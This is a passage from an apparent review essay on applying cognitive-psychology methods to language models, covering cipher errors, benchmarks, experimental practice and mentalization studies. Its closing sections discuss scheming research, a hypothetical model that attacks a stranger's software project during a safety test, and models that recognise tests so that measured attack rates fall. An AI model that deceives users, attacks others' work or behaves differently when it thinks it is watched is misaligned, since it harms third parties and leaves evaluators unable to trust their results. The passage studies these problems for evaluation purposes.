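When a model decodes a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded message. P(input | output) should therefore be zero for every other sentence, and P(output), the general probability of the sentence, should make no difference. But if the model estimates the fit imprecisely, several sentences remain possible, and the more probable ones have an advantage. In one test, the correct decoding was that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". If it estimated that "chanted" fitted the code ten times better but that "changed" was a hundred times more probable in that sentence, it would favour "changed" by ten to one.

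McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks. For the cipher task, they took probable sentences from a news service, replaced some words to make them less probable, and then shuffled the words. They encoded all three sets with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its results on other tasks followed the same pattern.

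| Task | GPT-4's accuracy on the favoured version | On the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a probable sentence | 53% when it is improbable |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% when the answer is a probable sentence | 2% when it is improbable |
| Encode a message in rot-13 | 21% when the message is probable | 11% when it is improbable |
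| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the most common variant | 23% for a rare variant |

The frequency of the task affected GPT-4's performance even more on ciphers. People use a shift of 13 letters (rot-13) to hide spoilers in online forums, but seldom use a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% with any other, whereas a person who can count back 13 letters can also count back 12. GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 10 as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be", when the correct answer was a sentence about a professor.

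These errors look odd to people, but they follow from an account of what the model learned to do. That account provides part of the explanation that Shiffrin and Mitchell found lacking in the GPT-3 study. Tests designed for people would probably not have revealed these errors. McCoy and colleagues argue that asking directly whether a model is like a human tends to exaggerate the likeness, since right answers look the same whoever gives them and human tests are designed to detect human mistakes. They recommend first describing the model in its own terms and then asking how far the description also fits people.

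McCoy and colleagues completed only the first step, because they did not give the tasks to people. People also read probable sentences more easily and do better at familiar tasks, so people and models may differ only in degree. McCoy and colleagues expect probability and familiarity to affect people less, since people can use working memory and explicit reasoning to apply the same procedure to every cipher shift. The scores are out of date and come from models that answered without working through the steps. When GPT-4 worked through them, its accuracy on ciphers rose substantially, but it still depended on how probable the answer was and how common the cipher was.

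### When the errors do match

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models* (Stella, Hills and Kenett, 2023), a letter about Binz and Schulz's study, argued that such work "needs to extend beyond human biases". McCoy's ciphers support this, because no list of human biases would have led researchers to compare a shift of 13 with a shift of 12.

Human-like errors also vary from one model to the next. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave trick questions to a series of OpenAI models. Larger models made more of the intuitive mistakes that people make, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided them, even when the researchers prevented step-by-step reasoning. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more advanced models answered questions about preferences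 more like people, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. An error that disappears after further training is weak evidence of a mechanism that all such models share with people, although training could also suppress the error without removing its cause.

Researchers can disagree even about whether a model's judgements match people's. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) asked models whether sentences were grammatical. The models were close to chance on some tasks, changed their answers when asked again and leaned towards "yes". *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues) instead compared the probabilities models gave to paired sentences, as Hu and Frank did, and found good agreement with people. *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther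 and Dentella, 2024) objected that this replaced a judgement about one sentence with a comparison of two, so people and models no longer faced the same test.

The probabilities show that the models had learned the grammatical distinctions. But the people in the original study had to answer the question, and the models could not reliably do that. The objection therefore counts against the claim that models judge sentences as people do, but much less against the claim that they have learned the grammar.

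Vision provides a stronger case for a shared mechanism. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that take both pictures and text. Like people, these models easily find an object with a unique feature, such as the only red shape in a picture. They do worse when the object is distinguished only by a combination of features, like a red square among red circles and blue squares, and worse still as the number of other objects grows. They also sometimes report a red circle when the picture contains only a red square and a blue circle.

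One theory explains all of this. A system that represents objects by features such as colour and shape, and processes many objects at once, will tend to attach features to the wrong objects. This should happen more often when the objects share more features, and the models' error rates follow that prediction. A model could hardly copy such errors from text about human psychology, because the errors depend on what is in each picture. People can reduce the confusion by attending to one object at a time, so the models resemble people most when people have to take in many objects at once.

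Ku and colleagues also describe a weaker parallel in judgements of probability. Coherent judgements satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

GPT-4's judgements depart from zero systematically, as people's do. When asked repeatedly about the same event, both GPT-4 and people vary most for events of intermediate probability. This second resemblance could easily arise without a shared mechanism, because many kinds of random noise would produce it. Judgements between 0 and 1 with a mean of *m* cannot have a variance above *m*(1 − *m*), which is largest at *m* = 0.5.

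### Three levels of explanation

Whether two systems share a mechanism also depends on the level at which they are compared. Ku and colleagues use three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. For a bird in flight, these are the laws of aerodynamics, the pattern of flapping or soaring, and the muscles and feathers. The vision models may resemble people at the algorithmic level even though artificial neurons differ greatly from biological ones. McCoy's argument starts at the computational level, with the problem of predicting text.

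Experiments on behaviour can suggest which steps a model might be taking, and researchers can then look inside the model for the information those steps require. As with the ConceptARC puzzles, finding the information does not show that the model uses it, so Ku and colleagues also call for tests that alter the model's internal activity. Companies often keep the weights of their leading models private, so outside researchers can study only how those models behave.

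*Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gathered several kinds of evidence. Researchers gave models pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 and asked how similar the two years were. The larger models behaved as if they judged each year by its distance from a reference point, on a roughly logarithmic scale. On this scale, the step from 10 to 20 years away counts as much as the step from 100 to 200. Human perception of many quantities follows a similar rule, the Weber–Fechner law.

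Some artificial neurons inside the models also represented years logarithmically. Early layers treated the years mainly as numbers, and deeper layers placed them relative to the reference point. But the researchers also found an uneven spacing of years in the training text. The human-like judgements may therefore come partly from how people write about time and partly from how the network encodes it. Altering the neurons and checking whether the ratings change would show whether those neurons produce the judgements.

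### Are there minds to study?

Some researchers think the likeness between people and AI systems is already well established. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, compares findings from 363 articles and concludes that human and artificial cognition seem to work through comparable mechanisms, since both rely on statistics, association and approximation. Tremblay also usefully warns against comparing AI with an ideal of rationality that people do not meet. But the description of these shared mechanisms is so broad that it also fits much simpler systems, and it does not predict that GPT-4 would decode text whose letters were shifted by 13 places but fail when they were shifted by 12.

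At the other extreme, the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest reject the idea that AI systems are minds. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that predicting human behaviour is not the same as explaining it. People had tables that predicted the tides long before they knew what caused them. Finding internal activity that correlates with brain activity is not enough either, because one could also find correlations between the parts of a digital clock and those of an analogue one. They also argue that training a system to match human cognition across all domains would take impossibly large resources, so existing systems can only be "decoys".

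The points about tides and clocks are sound, and they apply to every inference from matching behaviour to a matching mechanism. Van Rooij and Guest conclude more from the argument about resources than it supports. Even if no trained system could reproduce all of human cognition, one could still share a process with people, such as the mixing of features in vision. A system that disproves an Erdős conjecture has a real mathematical ability, whether or not it has a mind.

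Li and colleagues offer a way to do the experiments without settling whether models think like people. A task like Binz and Schulz's casino game assumes only that a model responds to its input in ways that controlled conditions can reveal. A personality questionnaire assumes much more, because its scores mean something only if the model has stable traits organised like a person's. Li and colleagues go beyond this cautious position when they call an LLM "the other mind" with its own subjective reality. Their study of years shows how models represent dates, which doesn't require any assumption about subjective experience.

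The same problem arises in research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. In their view, research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. He changed his mind after videotapes showed that Nim's teachers had prompted many of the signs.

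A model that deceives its users can do harm whatever the cause, so a developer doesn't have to prove that the model had a human-like intention before acting. But the cause matters for predicting what the model will do in other situations. If it deceived because the prompt suggested the role of a villain, it should stop when researchers remove the suggestion. If it was pursuing a goal, it should keep deceiving only while deception serves that goal better than honesty.

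## Influence on how AI models are evaluated

Several groups were already giving psychological tests to language models when Shiffrin and Mitchell's commentary appeared, so it may not have influenced later studies that use control conditions or analyse errors. Researchers who cite the commentary knew of it, but it may not have changed what they did.

### Who cites the commentary

Frank's *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition* (2023) lists the commentary among ten references, next to Binz and Schulz's study. Frank proposes using language models to study the human mind, which is different from evaluating the models.

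Jiang, Xu and colleagues added a citation to the commentary when they revised *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022). They count it among "prior studies" that had shown human-like behaviour in language models. This misdescribes it, because Shiffrin and Mitchell ran no experiments and warned against reading too much into human-like answers.

Jiang and colleagues gave six models a 120-item personality questionnaire. Some items describe the opposite of a trait, so a model that always picks the same option gets widely scattered scores. They therefore treated a small standard deviation as a sign of a stable personality, and reported that GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Alpaca, were as consistent as people. Their figures support this only for Alpaca, whose standard deviations on the five traits ranged from 0.87 to 1.08, close to the human averages of 0.99 to 1.06.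 GPT-3.5's ranged from 1.22 to 1.76.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025), which reports a mismatch between models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour, cites the commentary for the point that models have abilities and failures that standard language tests do not reveal. The researchers also recommend combining behavioural experiments with work on models' internal mechanisms to explain why models succeed or fail. Shiffrin and Mitchell had said that the GPT-3 study lacked such an explanation, but the researchers cite other work for their recommendation.

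The most recent citation of the commentary is also the most accurate. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite it for the difficulty of applying psychological methods to AI models and the mistakes in interpretation that can follow. But the commentary is one of nine works cited in a paragraph on earlier proposals, and Ying and colleagues attribute their own recommendations to decades of building computational models of human thought.

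Mitchell has continued to work on the same problems in her studies of analogies and ConceptARC puzzles, and in a 2025 keynote lecture at the AI conference NeurIPS. The written version of the lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, credits Frank's essay on studying children for its framing. It also refers to principles proposed by Rane and colleagues, Anna Ivanova, and Voudouris and colleagues, but does not mention the commentary. Her later work shows that she still holds the views in the commentary, but it does not show that the commentary persuaded others.

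The GPT-3 study's influence is easier to trace. Binz and Schulz later worked with other researchers on the review *Machine Psychology* and the benchmark CogBench, which both extend the study's approach.

### Rules for better experiments

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, cite the GPT-3 study in their text but not the commentary. They want each experiment to start from the hypothesis that a model with ability X will do Y and a model without it will do Z. If the model does Y, the researcher must rule out other causes. If it doesn't, the researcher must ask whether an unrelated difficulty prevented it.

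Hagendorff and colleagues criticise many existing studies for reusing published tasks word for word, which the model may have memorised, or for relying on a few prompts, when small changes in wording can change the answer. They recommend varying the wording, characters and order of events, with enough versions to show whether a behaviour recurs. They also advise shuffling the answer options, because models tend to give extra weight to the last one. Answers to personality and morality questionnaires shift with the prompt, so a result should count as a fact about the model only under that prompt.

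Ivanova's *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (2024) gives fourteen do's and don'ts, half on designing experiments and half on interpreting them. It cites a 2023 article by Mitchell, but not Shiffrin and Mitchell's commentary. Its main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of everyday knowledge. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small", and the solver has to decide what is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy.

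By 2020, language models scored over 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Other researchers then ran a control test in which they deleted the first half of each sentence. Nobody can tell whether "it" means a trophy or a suitcase from "because it's too small" alone, so the models should have done no better than chance. They did better, which means that some of their success on the full test came from associations between words, such as "racecar" and "fast".

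Writing thousands of new items creates other problems. Ivanova describes a larger version of the test, which online workers wrote and software filtered. It contained spelling mistakes and unwarranted assumptions, for example that someone good at mathematics is likely to be a professor.

Mitchell's lecture sets out six principles. Researchers should watch for their own anthropomorphism, run control experiments, vary the test items, look for mechanisms, distinguish performance from competence, and analyse errors and publish negative results. To show what control experiments can do, she discusses a 2007 report that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down.

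In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants seemed to prefer the hinderer instead. The first group answered in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. A replication by 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that such exchanges are rare in AI, where conference reviewers tend to dismiss them as incremental.

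The three sets of advice agree on controls and varied items but differ more on the rest. A dash in the table means that the recommendations do not include the practice.

| Practice | What it rules out | Hagendorff and colleagues | Ivanova | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control conditions | Another strategy that gives the same answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New or reworded items | Remembered answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
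| Several versions or tests | A result that depends on one wording or test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caution about human-like answers | Assuming a human-like mechanism | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Testing people under similar conditions | Wrong guesses about how people would do | – | Yes | – |
| Separating performance from competence | Mistaking an unrelated difficulty for a missing ability | Yes | In part | Yes |
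| Checking the scoring | Results that come from errors in marking | Yes | Yes | – |
| Analysing errors | Treating systems with equal scores as alike | – | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing negative results | A literature that contains only successes | – | – | Yes |

Hagendorff and colleagues are rated "in part" for caution because they also defend the use of psychological terms. They argue that a term such as "intuition" can help explain a model's behaviour even if nothing inside the model corresponds neatly to it, just as often nothing inside a person does. Mitchell doesn't list comparison with people as a principle, but she makes that comparison in her own studies.

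### Psychology experiments as benchmarks

In *CogBench* (2024), Julian Coda-Forno, Binz, Jane Wang and Schulz turned seven psychology experiments into a benchmark with ten measures of behaviour. Two of the experiments, the horizon task and the two-step task, had already appeared in the GPT-3 study.

| Experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Weight given to prior probabilities; weight given to new evidence |
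| Horizon task | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Restless bandit (choosing between options whose payouts drift) | Whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Instrumental learning | Speed of learning; learning more from good news than from bad |
| Two-step task | Model-based learning |
| Temporal discounting | Preference for smaller rewards sooner |
| Balloon task (each pump adds money but may burst the balloon) | Risk-taking |

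Coda-Forno and colleagues ran CogBench, a fixed set of tasks from cognitive psychology, on 35 models. Larger models, and models that developers had trained further on people's ratings of answers, performed better and behaved more like people. Models with openly available weights took fewer risks than proprietary ones. Asking models to reason step by step improved their handling of probabilities. All of these models are now old. A fixed set of tasks also has a lasting limitation, since it can reveal a difference between two models but doesn't let researchers add a new control condition to explain it.

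In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues cite CogBench as an example of inferring a model's strategy from its choices. They studied mentalization, or working out what others believe and intend in order to decide what to do. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A computer program played the employer for 150 rounds.

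The researchers compared several possible strategies. In the most sophisticated one, the player updates an estimate *P* of the probability that the employer will not inspect:

*P*(new) = *P*(old) + *ηδ*₁ + *κδ*₂.

Here *δ*₁ is the gap between what the employer just did and what the player expected, and *δ*₂ is the gap between what the player just did and what the player thinks the employer expected. The weights *η* and *κ* determine how much each gap matters. If *κ* is zero, the player tracks the employer but ignores that the employer is also tracking the player.

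GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human participants, and this strategy described both better than the alternatives did. But the best-fitting strategy can still fit poorly, so Sohail and colleagues used each one to simulate new games. For DeepSeek under an ordinary prompt, the simulated player worked in 66% of rounds, while the real one had worked in 1.4%. The simulation of GPT-5 matched how often the model worked, but it switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for the model itself. The study therefore goes further than the GPT-3 experiments towards describing how a model chooses, and its simulations show where the description fails.

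They also had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels of sophistication. For the models, the letters J, Q and Z replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors", because language models are biased towards some of those words over others. GPT-5 beat the human participants at every level. It did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse.

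### When people disagree with the answer key

Ying and colleagues tested the benchmarks used to evaluate AI models. They distinguish human-level AI, which matches people's accuracy, from human-like AI, which also resembles people in its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers. A benchmark for human-like AI needs data from people, but many such benchmarks have only one official answer per item.

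They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and other people's beliefs. 117 people gave 2,685 responses, about ten per item. Participants rated each answer option on a scale from 0 to 100 and also reported their confidence. On average, their answers agreed with the official labels 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%, and lowest on a test of whether remarks are supportive, at 45%, where guessing would give 50%. One remark from that test, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is officially labelled "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness.

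If seven in ten people agreed with the label on every item, the majority would support every label, so the average does not mean that 30% of the labels are wrong. The supportiveness result is more serious, because average agreement below half suggests that most people rejected some of the labels. In either case, a model that matched every label would not answer as people do. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the full spread of human answers. They chose benchmarks on subjective matters and do not extend the advice to tasks such as proving theorems, where copying human errors would be a fault.

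### Adoption in practice

Researchers who recommend these methods do not think the field has widely adopted them. Mitchell said in 2025 that AI evaluation had "largely ignored" control experiments, though varied test items were becoming more common. The abstract of her NeurIPS lecture, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, suggests that this neglect may partly explain why models with high scores still struggle with real tasks. In August 2026, Ying and colleagues still found "a surprising number" of tests that claimed to measure human-like performance without any human data. These are informed impressions rather than counts, and they concern published benchmarks more than the system cards that developers release with new models.

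Developers' practice matters because outside researchers cannot follow all of the advice. Ivanova notes that they cannot search a closed model's training data for test items or be sure of running the same version later. She suggests using open models for basic science and accepting less certain results from closed models when the question is practical, such as whether a model is safe.

Control conditions can also help with questions of this kind. For example, a model that attacks someone's software project during a safety test might have done so because it assumed the project was part of the exercise.

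The attack rate from the original scenario alone could not show whether the model attacked because it hadn't been told that the project belonged to a real, unrelated person. To check, researchers could replay the scenario many times with only that information added. If the attack rate stayed the same, the missing information would not explain the attacks.

Some of the practices in the table, such as comparing models with humans, matter less here. That comparison is needed to support a claim that a model is human-like, but an attack on a stranger's software is harmful whether or not a person would have done the same.

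### Subjects that recognise the test

A weakness of such a replay is that the model may not believe what it reads. Psychologists have a similar problem, because people who guess the purpose of an experiment may change their behaviour. Sohail and colleagues told their human participants that their opponent was another person when it was a program. Telling a model that its target is real also works only if the model believes it.

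A new version of a model might attack less often than the old one but also say more often that it is being tested. It could have become safer, or only better at spotting tests. If a model recognises the test in a share *q* of runs, the attack rate that researchers observe is

*r* = *q* × *r*(recognised) + (1 − *q*) × *r*(unrecognised).

In a hypothetical example, a model attacks in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and 30% of the others. If it recognises 20% of runs, researchers will observe attacks in 24.4% of all runs. If a later version recognises 80%, the figure falls to 7.6%, even though the model is still as likely to attack when it thinks the situation is real. Tests could also overstate how often a model would attack in real situations, if it attacks more freely in tests because it assumes that nobody will get hurt.

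A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so leaving out the runs in which it mentions one would not solve the problem. Researchers can instead vary the clues at random, for example by making the names and files in a scenario more or less realistic, and see whether the attack rate changes. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also try to suppress the activity that represents being in a test while keeping the scenario the same. If attacks then become more common, the original rate probably underestimated how often the model would attack outside the test.
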